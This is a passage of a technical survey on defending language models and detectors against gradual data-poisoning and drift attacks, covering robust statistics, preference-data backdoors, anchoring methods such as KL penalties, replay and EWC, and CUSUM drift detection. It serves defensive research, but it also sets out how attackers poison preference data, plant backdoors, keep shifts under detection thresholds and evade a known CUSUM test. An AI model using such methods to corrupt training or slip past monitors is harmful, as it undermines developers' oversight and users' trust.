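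### Antidote, a robust traffic detector

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) applies these ideas to the PCA traffic detector. PCA finds the directions with the largest variance, which chaff can raise. Antidote instead uses the directions with the largest median absolute deviation (MAD), which changes little when chaff affects only a minority of the readings.

Nelson describes the procedure in detail. Antidote first centres the data on the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the readings. No formula gives the direction with the largest MAD, so Antidote searches for it with an algorithm that Croux and colleagues published in 2007. The algorithm starts with a candidate direction w and combines it with each of the measured links in turn:

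w(φ) = cos φ · w + sin φ · e

Here e is the direction in which only one link's traffic changes. The algorithm tries a grid of angles φ, keeps the one that gives the largest MAD, and repeats the search over a narrower range of angles. After choosing a direction, it removes that component from the data and looks for the next one.

The alarm threshold also has to be robust, or an attacker could raise it instead of turning the directions. The original threshold assumed that residuals (the parts of the readings that the normal directions don't explain) follow a normal distribution. Nelson found that large residuals were more common than this, and used a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. The threshold is

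Q = c + b · ln(1/(2β))

where c is the median of the squared residuals, b is a fixed multiple of their MAD, and β is the false alarm rate that the operator accepts. With the original formula, Antidote would have flagged far too much normal traffic.

In the one-week tests, floods evaded Antidote about half as often as they evaded the PCA detector for the same amount of chaff. Without poisoning, Antidote was slightly worse than PCA, but with 5% extra traffic it was better. It also largely removed the blind spot on the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles.

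Chaff planned with full knowledge of the network worked best against PCA but worst against Antidote. Chaff added at random times was about as effective against Antidote as against PCA. Nelson attributes this to random chaff shifting roughly half of the readings by a constant amount, which leaves two clusters of similar size and no clear majority for a robust method to fit.

The difference was larger in the simulations of the boiling frog attack. When traffic on the attacked links grew by 1% or 2% a week, fewer than 20% of floods evaded Antidote after ten weeks. At 2% growth, the PCA detector missed more than half by then. At 5% or 15% growth, the share of floods that evaded Antidote peaked after a few weeks and then fell, because Antidote rejected more and more of the chaff.

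Robust statistics therefore changed which attack was worth trying. An attacker had little to gain by attacking PCA slowly. Against Antidote, fast attacks became less effective after a few weeks, while slow ones kept becoming slightly more effective, although they seemed to level off eventually.

These results probably overstate Antidote's performance somewhat, because the simulated traffic followed the same pattern every week and nobody designed chaff specifically to defeat the new detector. Nelson thought it unlikely that any chaff could make Antidote fail completely, but left open what the worst attack would be.

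### Filtering in many dimensions

The median is harder to generalise to data with many coordinates. In normal data with d independent coordinates, each with standard deviation 1, a typical point lies about √d from the mean. With 10,000 coordinates, that distance is 100, so any gate that accepts honest points must also accept attack points that far away. If 5% of the points lie at that distance in the same direction, they move the mean by 5.

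Taking the median of each coordinate separately does no better. An attacker with a 5% share can move each of the 10,000 medians by 0.066, which together moves the estimate a distance of 6.6. The spatial median has a similar weakness, which matters less for Antidote's 54 coordinates than it would for a neural network's billions of weights. The Tukey median, a better generalisation, combines information from every possible direction, but it is impractical to compute.

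Diakonikolas, Kane and others found a practical method in 2016, and Lai, Rao and Vempala independently found another. Both use the fact that outliers can move the mean far only if many of them lie on the same side, which Diakonikolas and Kane call a "conspiracy". Outliers in random directions mostly cancel out and can safely stay in the data. But if a share ε of the points moves the mean by δ in some direction, those points must lie δ/ε out in that direction on average. They therefore add at least

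ε · (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance in that direction, which would otherwise be 1. With a 5% share, moving the mean by 5 adds 500 to the variance, and moving it by 0.5 adds 5.

The filter finds the direction with the largest variance. If that variance is close to what honest data would produce, the mean must be close to correct, and the filter returns it. Otherwise it removes or downweights the points furthest out in that direction and repeats. This discards some honest data, but more of the attacker's. The remaining error depends on the attacker's share of the data and not on the number of dimensions.

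The method has two limits against gradual drift attacks. It lets small shifts through, because a 5% share that moves the mean by 0.1 adds only 0.2 to the variance, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The filter also requires a rough estimate of how honest data vary. This may be reasonable for measurement noise, but nobody can specify in advance how people's opinions will differ.

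### Small shifts over many rounds

Research on distributed training shows what an attacker can do with small shifts. In distributed training, many machines, called workers, each use their own data to compute a proposed change to a model's weights, and a server combines the proposals. In federated learning, the workers may be users' own devices, so the server cannot check their data. A single false proposal could ruin an average, so researchers replaced averaging with medians, trimmed means and similar rules.

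*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an attacker could defeat all the defences tested. Honest proposals vary because each worker trains on different data. If the corrupt workers all deviate in the same direction but stay within this normal variation, some honest proposals are more extreme than theirs, and a rule that discards outliers keeps the corrupt ones. With 20% of the workers corrupt, the attack reduced an image classifier's accuracy by 50%. It could also plant a backdoor without reducing accuracy, and the attacker needed to see only the corrupt workers' data.

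All of those defences judged each round separately. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that this is a fundamental weakness. For any rule that doesn't track individual workers across rounds, there are training problems on which the error stays above a fixed multiple of

δσ²/μ

however long training lasts. Here δ is the share of corrupt workers, σ² is the variance of honest proposals, and μ measures how strongly the honest data pull the model back as it moves away from the best weights.

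To see why in a simplified case, suppose the combined proposal is off by b in every round. The model drifts until the pull from the honest data, μ times the distance, equals b, so it settles at a distance of b/μ. In directions where the honest data have little effect, μ is small and the model can end up very far away. This may apply to a language model's answers on an obscure subject.

Tracking each worker over time helps reveal a consistent push because honest variation averages out. Suppose honest proposals vary with a standard deviation of 1 and a corrupt worker always adds 0.5. That shift is too small to notice in one round. Over 100 rounds, however, the standard deviation of an honest worker's average falls to 0.1, which puts the corrupt worker's average about five standard deviations away from the honest mean.

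Karimireddy and colleagues therefore had each worker send a running average of its proposals. They also introduced a new rule for combining them, which starts from the previous round's result v and computes

v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

Given proposals x₁ to xₙ and a maximum distance τ, the rule pulls any proposal further than τ from the reference point v back to that distance instead of discarding it, so no worker can move the result by more than τ/n. Without running averages, this rule also lost a lot of accuracy under the attack by Baruch and colleagues. Adding them brought it close to the accuracy of training without an attacker in tests with 25 workers, 5 of them corrupt.

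*Online Robust Mean Estimation* (Kane, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023) examines how much memory helps in a setting closer to user feedback. In one example, a company asks the same group of users to rate a series of new features, but a competitor may have registered some of the accounts. If the company filters each round separately, the total error (the square root of the summed squared errors) can grow in proportion to √T over T rounds. If it keeps each user's whole record and filters again after every round, the total error grows only with log T. Ignoring constants, the growth factor over 10,000 rounds is about 9 instead of 100. Carrying over only each user's trust score from the last round is not enough in the worst case.

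This bound holds even if an attacker behaves well for a long time to build trust, provided the share of corrupt users is small. But both this method and running averages require the same sources to return under the same identities. If an attacker can corrupt different workers in every round, the lower bound that Karimireddy and colleagues proved applies to every rule.

### When a limit on each round is not enough

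Small shifts need not add up if the detector recalculates its median from scratch each week. If the attacker supplies 5% of each week's data, the median is off by at most 0.066 standard deviations, however long the attack lasts, because each week's honest data are still centred on 0. Kloft and Laskov found the same kind of permanent limit for an average when the attacker's share of the data is capped. The limit fails in three situations.

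An attacker who supplies a small share of the data over the long term may still supply most of the data in one training window. Someone who supplies 5% of a year's data but sends all of it in one week supplies about 73% of that week's data. A detector that trains on one week at a time would then train mostly on the attacker's data. Longer windows prevent such a burst from forming a majority.

A moving gate can also discard the honest data that hold the median in place. Suppose the detector accepts only points within a certain distance of its current median, then recalculates the median from the accepted points. The attacker always sends points above the median that the detector will accept. The next table gives the results for normally distributed honest data. Its last column shows the attacker's share above which the median never settles.

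| Gate accepts points within | Lasting shift with a 5% share | Share that moves the median without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any distance | 0.066 | 50% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.067 | 45% |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.076 | 36% |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.17 | 17% |

Tightening the gate to keep out bad data can make a robust estimate such as the median much less robust. The median keeps nearly all of its protection when the gate is loose, but when the gate is very tight, an attacker who controls only about a sixth of the data can move the detector wherever they want.

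Finally, honest data may shift in response to the model, which magnifies the shift of a median just as it magnifies that of an average. If the honest centre moves 90% as far as the median, the lasting shift grows from 0.066 to 0.66 standard deviations. If it moves the full distance, each round adds another 0.066, and the median moves two standard deviations in about 30 rounds.

### Robust methods for human ratings

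The simplest protection for ratings is to limit how many each account can contribute. Hillel and colleagues used 200 poisoned examples. With a cap of five ratings per account in each training set, an attacker would need 40 accounts to supply that many, or about 4,000 if the developer also trained on only one in a hundred rated conversations.

The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to open accounts. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with identification. A developer can do this with paid raters, but it is much harder for a free product with hundreds of millions of users. Fake accounts also weaken any defence based on past behaviour, because an attacker can abandon an account once it has a bad record. Giving new accounts little weight would help, though it would delay the influence of new honest users.

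Another difficulty is that users rate answers in their own conversations, so two people rarely rate the same answer and there is usually no set of ratings from which to take a median. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid this problem by estimating each person's preferences as a list of weights on features of an answer, such as its length or politeness, and then taking the median of each weight across people. If four people give a feature a weight of 1 and a fifth exaggerates to −100, the mean is −19.2 but the median is 1.

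Their work is theoretical and concerns people who misreport their preferences to get a model that suits them better. They prove that with one existing method, one such person can make the model almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about. But they also prove that any method that completely removes the incentive to misreport for k people achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. This follows from a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options.

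The median method avoids this result by assuming that the model can adjust each feature independently and by accepting a small remaining incentive. That incentive shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each person makes. The method therefore needs many comparisons per person, which conflicts with a cap on ratings per account, since five ratings are far too few to estimate someone's preferences on dozens of features. It would suit a few hundred paid raters much better than millions of occasional users.

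Recent experiments have mostly tested filters that need less computation and score one training example at a time, with discouraging results. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested statistical detectors on poisoned preference data for an image generator. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean pairs, the best detector caught 8.6% of the poisoned ones. In a set of 10,000 pairs with 100 poisoned, it would remove about 9 poisoned pairs and 495 clean ones. The paper also argues that methods designed for random errors give little protection, because they weaken the attacker's influence on training but don't change its direction.

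*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested a filter that removes the examples that are hardest for a model to learn. The attacker had added examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data of a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, making up 1% of the set. Removing the hardest half of the data eliminated only 48% of the poison, about as much as removing half at random would. This is probably because the model could already refuse requests, so the poisoned examples weren't unusually hard to learn. A gradual drift attack has the same advantage whenever each example differs only slightly from what the model already does.

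Using a separate model to learn people's preferences doesn't remove the effect of poisoned labels either. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small model learned from human labels and then labelled new data for a larger one. The method tolerated mild noise and imbalance in the human labels, but as the share of poisoned labels grew, the small model's own labels increasingly favoured harmful answers, and this bias passed to the larger model.

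Robust methods are also weak against backdoors. *SAFER* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Pathmanathan and colleagues in which poisoning 0.5% of preference pairs was enough to plant a backdoor in a model trained with DPO. A median over all the data would easily withstand a 0.5% share, but the attacker supplies nearly all the examples that contain the trigger. (Adding clean examples can even strengthen some backdoors, as Clarke and colleagues found.)

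### Sincere minorities

A more basic objection is that robust methods can discard input from honest people whose views are unusual. Karimireddy and colleagues showed a version of this without an attacker. They trained a classifier on handwritten digits, with each digit half as common as the one before. Median-type rules treated proposals based on the eight least common digits as outliers, so they reached only 75% accuracy, which is the share of the two most common digits. Trimmed means and the rule that shortens extreme proposals did not have this problem.

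Shortening is therefore better than discarding when minority views matter, because everyone keeps some influence, though that includes attackers. If 10% of raters consider an answer offensive, the ratings look the same whether those raters are fake accounts or members of a group the answer insults. As with real and imitated drift, the developer needs outside information to tell the two apart.

Even choosing raters by an apparently neutral measure of quality can change what a model learns. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined ratings of how harmful various texts were. More consistent raters judged the texts more harmful on average. Keeping only the most consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and keeping only the least consistent reversed it on 11. A developer who removed inconsistent raters to guard against attackers could unintentionally make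 the model's standard of harm stricter.

Raters' preferences cannot be checked against correct answers, as factual labels usually are. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference data have no ground truth and that annotators really do differ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, asks whether training should aim for the average preference, the preference of a particular group, a personalised one or a robust combination. The choice determines whose disagreement counts as error, so it is partly a question of values.

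One compromise is to calculate a robust estimate within each group of users and then combine the estimates with fixed weights. This protects a minority from being outvoted, but an attacker needs fewer fake accounts to corrupt one group's estimate than to corrupt an estimate pooled across all users. If a group makes up 2% of all accounts, an attacker who creates as many fake accounts as the group has members, and claims membership for them, controls half of the group, which is the breakdown point of its median.

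## Anchoring updates to a fixed reference

Robust statistics rely on an honest majority, which may not exist for an obscure subject or a small group of users. Anchoring doesn't need one, because it limits how far an update can move the model from a reference that the incoming data cannot change.

The usual anchor in preference tuning is a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model. The developer adjusts the weights to maximise

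average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the frozen reference model and β is the price of departing from it. If training fully succeeds, the new model gives response y to prompt x with a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

where R is the reward. A response that earns 1 more than its alternative therefore gains 1/β in log-odds. If the reference model gave that response 1% of the time, the new model gives it 2.7% of the time with β = 1, but 99.6% of the time with β = 0.1. The penalty makes departures costly, but it doesn't rule out any particular change.

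### Fixed and moving anchors

A developer who limits how far a model can move in each round of updates has to choose a reference to measure from. Measuring from the previous version limits the change in each round but not the total change, though it is a natural choice because training starts from that version and the model can keep adapting.

Suppose a chatbot's answers about a company vary in how favourable they are, following a normal distribution, and an attacker wants to raise the mean. If two normal distributions have the same standard deviation σ and their means differ by s, the KL divergence between them is

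s² / (2σ²)

If a developer stops each round when the KL reaches 0.02, the model can shift by 0.2 standard deviations per round. The table shows where it can end up after ten rounds.

| Reference model | Shift after one round | Shift after ten rounds | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version, every shift in the same direction | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Previous version, shifts in random directions | 0.2 | about 0.6 | about 0.2 |
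| Original model | 0.2 | at most 0.2 | at most 0.02 |

If each update is anchored to the previous version, an attacker who pushes in the same direction for ten rounds moves the model ten times as far as in one round. Its KL from the original is then a hundred times the budget for one round, because KL grows with the square of the distance. The developer could easily miss this, since each round's record shows 0.02 and the ten records add up to only 0.2. In the original model, 2.3% of answers were more than two standard deviations more favourable than the average. The share of answers above that same threshold rises to 3.6% after a shift of 0.2 standard deviations (one round) and to 50% after a shift of 2.0 (ten rounds).

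A penalty has the same weakness as a strict budget. If the attacker can produce the same rewards every round, a model anchored to its previous version gains another 1/β in log-odds each time. Ten rounds with β = 1 then have the same effect as one round with β = 0.1. With a fixed anchor, further rounds with the same rewards change nothing once the model has reached its best trade-off between reward and penalty.

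Like the honest data in Kloft and Laskov's model, a fixed anchor pulls the centre back harder the further it moves. Unlike with honest data, an attacker cannot outnumber the anchor or cause a gate to reject it.

Guo and colleagues' method, SafeAnchor, combines a moving anchor and a fixed one. Its KL penalty compares each new model with the previous version, while its refusal check compares the new model's refusal rate with the original model's. If the rate falls below 95% of the original, the developer trains the model for 200 more steps on a mixture of safety examples and task data, and for up to 200 more if that isn't enough. The moving KL anchor may help explain why SafeAnchor's safety score declined steadily over five updates, but Guo and colleagues did not test a fixed KL anchor.

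### Changes that an average hides

Even a fixed anchor can miss a large change on a few prompts, because developers usually average the KL over many prompts. If a model goes from giving a false answer 1% of the time to 99% of the time, the KL on that prompt is 4.5. If only one prompt in 100,000 is about that subject, this adds 0.000045 to the average. If the limit on the average KL is 0.02, an attacker could in principle reverse the model's answers on one prompt in 225.

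The reference terms in KTO and DPO are also weak because they reduce the effect of a rating only after the model's probabilities have changed a lot. Hillel and colleagues used β = 0.1, and their attacker chose prompts on which the model gave the false answer about half the time. The probability of such an answer can at most double, so its log-ratio to the reference model cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69. Multiplied by 0.1, this is too small to change the KTO loss much. In DPO with the same β, each example's weight in the gradient is still 54% of its initial value after the odds of the preferred response have risen 22,000-fold.

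Both methods also calculate these terms only on training examples. They do not directly limit how the model answers rephrased versions of the same questions, and those are the answers the attacker wants to change.

In an experiment by Bach and colleagues, a KL penalty did little to preserve refusals. They fine-tuned three models on general instructions, then mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, without safety examples. Penalizing departures from the original model reduced the average attack success rate only from 36.7% to 33.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 44.2% to 43.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen3-4B, the rate rose from 16.6% to 17.8%. Ordinary task data contain few requests that a model should refuse, so a penalty measured on them may barely increase when the model stops refusing.

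That can't be the whole explanation, because another anchor used only task data and still worked when few or none of the examples were harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* includes a method that keeps the model's last-layer activations on each training example close to those of the original model. After Llama 2 trained on mathematics, attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time with this method and 66% without it. The rate stayed below 3% when 10% of the training data were harmful, but jumped to 56% when 20% were. A developer who had tested the anchor only at 10% would have had no warning of this failure.

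### Penalties on individual weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) anchors the weights instead of the model's outputs. The developer first measures how sensitive the model's behaviour on safety examples is to each weight. Training then minimises

task error + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of a weight in the original model, θᵢ is its current value, Fᵢ is its sensitivity and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Das and colleagues give an example with two weights whose sensitivities are 9 and 1. Moving the more sensitive weight by 1 adds the same penalty as moving the other by 3, so training tends to put new knowledge in weights where it does less damage to safety.

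For small changes, half of this weighted sum approximates the KL divergence on the examples used to measure the sensitivities. EWC can therefore approximate a KL penalty on safety prompts without using those prompts again. But it treats each weight separately, so it can greatly underestimate the effect of a coordinated change. Suppose refusals depend on the sum of 1,000 equally sensitive weights. If all of them move by the same small amount in the same direction, the actual KL divergence is 1,000 times EWC's estimate. EWC gives the same penalty if half move up and half move down by that amount, even though refusals don't change at all.

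EWC has had mixed results. In *Unforgotten Safety*, it lowered the attack success rate after mathematics training from 66% to 45%, and after code training from 46% to 9%. But the code-trained model solved only 8.5% of a set of programming problems with EWC, compared with 20.7% without it. Over the four updates by Bach and colleagues, EWC lowered the average attack success rate from 36.7% to 17.4% for Qwen2.5, but only from 44.2% to 40.2% for Llama-3.1. On a second set of harmful requests, Llama-3.1 did slightly worse with EWC than without it.

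Guo and colleagues also tested EWC over three updates, but recalculated the sensitivities for each update. With this method, Llama 2's safety score ended at 52.1, compared with 43.6 for unprotected training and 91.4 for the original model.

Das and colleagues combine a sensitivity-weighted penalty with other penalties that keep the changes needed for the new task separate from those that affect safety. They report up to 50% less loss of safety than with standard fine-tuning, and little or no drop in task performance.

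### Replaying safety examples

In replay, a developer mixes a fixed set of safety examples into every update. The developer can train the model on approved answers to these examples, or use distillation, which trains the model to match the original model's probabilities on them.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated the two. They added the same 500 safety examples to each update in their sequences of three, which covered code, summaries and science questions. The examples were 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. The table gives the final results, averaged over three task orders. "Harmless refused" is the share of requests the model declined from a difficult set of harmless requests that sound alarming.

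| Training | Mistral-7B: attacks succeeded | Mistral-7B: harmless refused | Llama-3-8B: attacks succeeded | Llama-3-8B: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Approved answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Original model's probabilities | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

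Distillation kept both models close to where they started, and Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests. Approved answers made Mistral much safer than the original, but also led it to refuse two-thirds of the difficult harmless requests. On an easier set of harmless requests, Llama's refusals rose from 4.8% to 24.9% with approved answers alone and to 10.5% with both methods.

The models still learned. Mistral's final score on code, for instance, was between 53 and 54 with or without replay. A developer who measured only task performance would have missed the large rise in unnecessary refusals. Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples reduced Mistral's refusals of the difficult harmless requests by 11 to 15 points in the two task orders tested, but attacks succeeded 1 to 6 points more often.

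Replay also worked when the training data contained harmful examples. *Unforgotten Safety* trained Llama 2 on mathematics data in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples were harmful. With distillation on 250 stored safety examples, attacks succeeded 2.3%, 3.5% and 4.8% of the time, compared with 77% to 85% without protection. With 10% harmful data, even 50 stored examples kept the rate at 3.5%. The model's mathematics score fell by about one or two points, and it refused 14% of harmless requests instead of 1%.

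A related method uses stored examples only to correct the direction of each training step. Let g be the gradient of the task error and s the gradient of the error on the safety examples. If g · s is negative, a step that improves the task would damage safety, so the method replaces g with

g − (g · s / ‖s‖²) · s

The corrected step should leave the safety error unchanged to a first approximation. On clean mathematics data, this worked almost as well as distillation, with a 0.9% attack success rate, but the rate rose to 16.6% with 10% harmful data. The method prevents a step from increasing the error on the stored examples, but it doesn't pull the model back after safety has declined in other ways.

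Replay worked less well in tests by Guo and colleagues. Mixing 10% safety examples into each update left Llama 2's safety score at 64.8 after three updates and 50.9 after five. Their score includes truthfulness and bias, which refusal examples may do little to protect. Their safety data and training settings also differed from the other study's, so the two studies don't show how well replay works over a long series of updates.

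### Selecting training samples by gradient

Bach and colleagues tried to protect refusals without safety examples, by avoiding the training data most likely to damage those refusals. For each batch, their method discards examples with an unusually high or low error. It then trains on the remaining examples whose gradients are closest to the median in size, keeping a fifth of the original batch.

The following table gives attack success rates averaged over the four successive updates. The column for a random fifth shows how much of the benefit came just from using less data.

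| Model | All data | Random fifth | Fifth nearest the median gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

Compared with using all the data, average task scores were slightly higher for Qwen2.5, almost the same for Llama and four points higher for Qwen3. Choosing the smallest gradients instead made all three models even safer but lowered task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The method needs 51% more computation. Capping the size of each training step was much less effective, with a rate of 31.2% for Qwen2.5, so the benefit doesn't come only from taking smaller steps.

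This method is promising against accidental damage but is a poor anchor against a gradual drift attack. It calculates gradients with the current model, so the selection rule changes as the model does, as it would in a detector that screens its own training data. It also selects examples by the size of their gradients, regardless of direction. An attacker could supply examples with moderate gradients that all push the model the same way, and the method would favour them over harmless examples with larger gradients.

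### Preserving the geometry of refusal

Other methods identify the directions that refusals depend on and limit how much training changes the model along them. SafeAnchor does this in weight space. It measures gradients on 500 safety examples to find the directions that matter most, about eight per layer, which account for 90% of the variation. It then removes most of each task update's component along those directions.

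Most of SafeAnchor's safety gain came from this projection. By itself, it raised Llama 2's safety score after three updates from 43.6 to 82.4. Adding the KL penalty raised the score to 83.7, and adding the check on refusals raised it to 85.2. The full method reduced the average task score from 62.7 to 61.4. Removing the safety directions completely, instead of relaxing the rule where they matter less, reduced the task score to 58.3 without making the model safer.

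RefusalGuard, by Asif and Amiri, works on activations. It freezes the original model and trains small modules that edit its activations. Training minimises

task error + λ · ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

where h is an activation before the edit, h′ is the activation after it, and P keeps only the part of the change that lies in the refusal directions of the original model. The module can change other directions freely.

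Asif and Amiri trained models on ten harmful examples to test whether RefusalGuard would protect them. Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 70.5% of the time on one test set after ordinary LoRA training, compared with 0.9% with RefusalGuard. For Gemma-2-9B, the rates were 69.0% and 1.3%. The protected models were less accurate at mathematics than the LoRA versions, scoring 67% instead of 76% for Llama and 60% instead of 71% for Gemma.

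A developer can also correct the weights after training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested Safe LoRA, which compares the model before and after its safety training and projects suspicious updates onto the difference. After three updates, Llama's attack success rate was 20.3% with one setting of Safe LoRA and 38.3% without it, but refusals of difficult harmless requests rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. The same setting made Mistral slightly less safe, while a much stricter one brought Mistral's attack success rate back near its original level in the one task order tested.

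These methods assume that the directions measured at the start remain the important ones. In the replay experiments, Mistral's refusal direction stayed almost unchanged under distillation, with a cosine similarity of 0.976 (1 would mean an identical direction). Attacks still succeeded 46.7% of the time, because preserving the geometry also preserved the original model's behaviour, including its failures.

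### How far attackers tested these anchors

Most of these experiments had no attacker in the training data, and none had an attacker that adapted to the defence from one update to the next.

| Study | Successive updates | Harmful training data | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | 3 | None | None |
| Bach and colleagues | 4 | None | None |
| Guo and colleagues | 3 to 5 | None | Only on the finished model |
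| *Unforgotten Safety* | 1 | 10% to 30% | None |
| Asif and Amiri | 1 | Ten examples | None |

Guo and colleagues attacked the finished models with strings of text that a program had optimised to prevent refusals. The SafeAnchor model still refused 78% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for the unprotected one. They used only 20 optimisation steps instead of the usual 500, so a full attack would probably succeed more often. Even a full attack would not test whether an attacker could corrupt the updates, because it targets weaknesses in the finished model.

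An attacker who knew the anchor would look for changes the anchor does not measure. Replay of refusal examples may not protect what a model says about a company, and a limit on refusal directions may not protect its political views. The defences had high success rates against clean data or a fixed set of harmful examples, but this is weak evidence that they would stop a patient attacker who can observe each release.

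### What to anchor to

A fixed original is a useful reference because nobody can move it by supplying training data, but it may be wrong. The original Mistral answered more than half of the harmful requests, so distillation would be a bad choice for it. For Llama, distillation preserved a tendency to refuse nearly three-quarters of the difficult harmless requests.

A fixed anchor also blocks legitimate changes in norms. Suppose people's considered view of a fair answer shifts by one standard deviation. If KL divergence from the original model is limited to 0.02, the model can move only 0.2 standard deviations toward the new view and stays 0.8 behind indefinitely. If the same limit is measured from the previous version instead, the model can catch up in five rounds, but an attacker who imitates a legitimate change can move it just as quickly. Like a drift detector, an anchor does not distinguish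 the legitimate change from the imitation.

Moving the anchor slowly is a compromise, but it only delays the attacker. If the anchor moves a tenth of the way toward the new model after each round, a consistent attacker can shift the example chatbot by 0.02 standard deviations per round after the first. Reaching 2.0 then takes about 90 rounds instead of ten, which is less than three weeks for a model that changes every five hours.

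Developers can resolve part of this dispute by anchoring some behaviours more strictly than others. Replay already does this, because it holds the model to stored answers on safety questions while leaving it free to learn code or German. A developer could keep a strict, fixed anchor for refusals to help with serious harm and a looser one for style, and let factual answers follow new evidence. Choosing an anchor is harder where norms are both important and contested, such as what a model should say about a political conflict.

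Approved answers can also serve as the reference, which ties the model to a standard that people have chosen instead of to an earlier model's mistakes. For Mistral, training on approved answers nearly eliminated harmful answers but caused many unnecessary refusals. Someone also has to decide which answers to approve and keep them up to date. An attacker would have an incentive to influence those people or tamper with the stored examples.

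Some anchors need updating for purely technical reasons. SafeAnchor recalculates its safety directions after each update and merges them with the old ones. Without this step, the final safety score was five points lower, because the directions that matter change as the model learns. An anchor based on the model's answers to fixed questions doesn't have this problem, though the questions can become outdated.

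Periodic re-anchoring is meant to allow deliberate change without letting each update move the reference. The developer keeps one anchor for a series of updates, then human reviewers examine the latest model and approve it as the next anchor only if they can justify the changes. In the worked example, a review after every ten updates would limit the shift over 100 updates to 2.0 standard deviations, compared with 20 if every update became the new anchor.

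Reviewers need to compare each new model with the original as well as with the last anchor, so that they can see the accumulated change. If they compare it only with the last anchor, they will see a shift of 0.2 each time and may approve every step, in which case the review only slows the drift. To judge whether the accumulated change is legitimate, they would also need evidence from outside the update loop, such as a change in the law or a survey of people whose ratings did not enter training.

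Even imperfect reviewers could greatly limit drift. If each review had an independent 30% chance of catching an unjustified shift, an attacker would get through 2.3 reviews on average before being caught, and would move the anchor by about 0.5 standard deviations. However, the chances are unlikely to be independent. Reviewers who use the same questions each time will probably keep missing the same changes, especially on rare prompts. Each approval would make the missed changes part of the new reference.

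## Detecting slow drift and rolling back

A gradual drift attack keeps each unjustified change small so that reviewers don't notice and reject it. Some statistical tests can detect the drift by adding up small deviations until the total is too large to be due to chance. The developer can then return to an earlier version of the model, but this undoes only part of the damage.

### The cumulative sum test

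The best-known test of this kind is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. The operator chooses a baseline, measures how far each new observation x lies above it in standard deviations, and keeps a running total:

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + xₖ − b)

Subtracting the allowance b at every step keeps ordinary variation from building up in the total S, which never falls below zero. The test raises an alarm when S passes a threshold.

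Suppose the data drift upward by 0.01 standard deviations per step, the allowance is 0.25, the threshold is 5, and the noise averages out. For the first 25 steps the drift doesn't exceed the allowance, so the total stays at zero. It then grows by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on, and passes 5 at step 57. By then the data have moved only 0.57 standard deviations, which is too little to notice in a single observation.

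With normally distributed noise, these settings would cause a false alarm about once every 140 observations. Raising the threshold to 8 would make false alarms about one-fifth as frequent and delay the alarm in the example by only eight steps, from step 57 to step 65.

Many operators let the baseline follow the data so that legitimate change doesn't set off alarms. Suppose the baseline moves a tenth of the way toward each new observation. It falls behind the data until it trails by 0.1 standard deviations, then moves at the same rate as the data. This gap is below the allowance, so the total stays at zero and the test never raises an alarm, however far the data drift.

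| How far the baseline moves toward each observation | Fastest steady drift that never causes an alarm | Steps to move the data by 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | None | Impossible without an alarm |
| 1% | 0.0025 per step | 800 |
| 10% | 0.025 per step | 80 |

Like a fixed anchor, a fixed baseline limits how far an attacker can go, while a moving one limits only the attacker's speed.

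However, a fixed baseline can be wrong from the start. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) monitored language models whose performance declined as a conversation grew longer. The decline began at the first turn, so the turns meant to define normal performance already contained it. Even in tests without this background decline, a CUSUM rule tuned on GPT-4o-mini worked poorly on other models, detecting a planned drift in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B.

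### Attackers who know the test

An attacker who knows the settings of a fixed-baseline CUSUM can shift the data without triggering an alarm. In the example without noise, a constant shift of 0.25 standard deviations never raises the total. The attacker could also hold a shift of 0.5 for 20 steps, which brings the total to exactly 5, and then send normal data for 20 steps to bring it back to zero. But over n steps, undetected shifts cannot add up to more than 0.25n + 5, so their long-run average cannot exceed the allowance.

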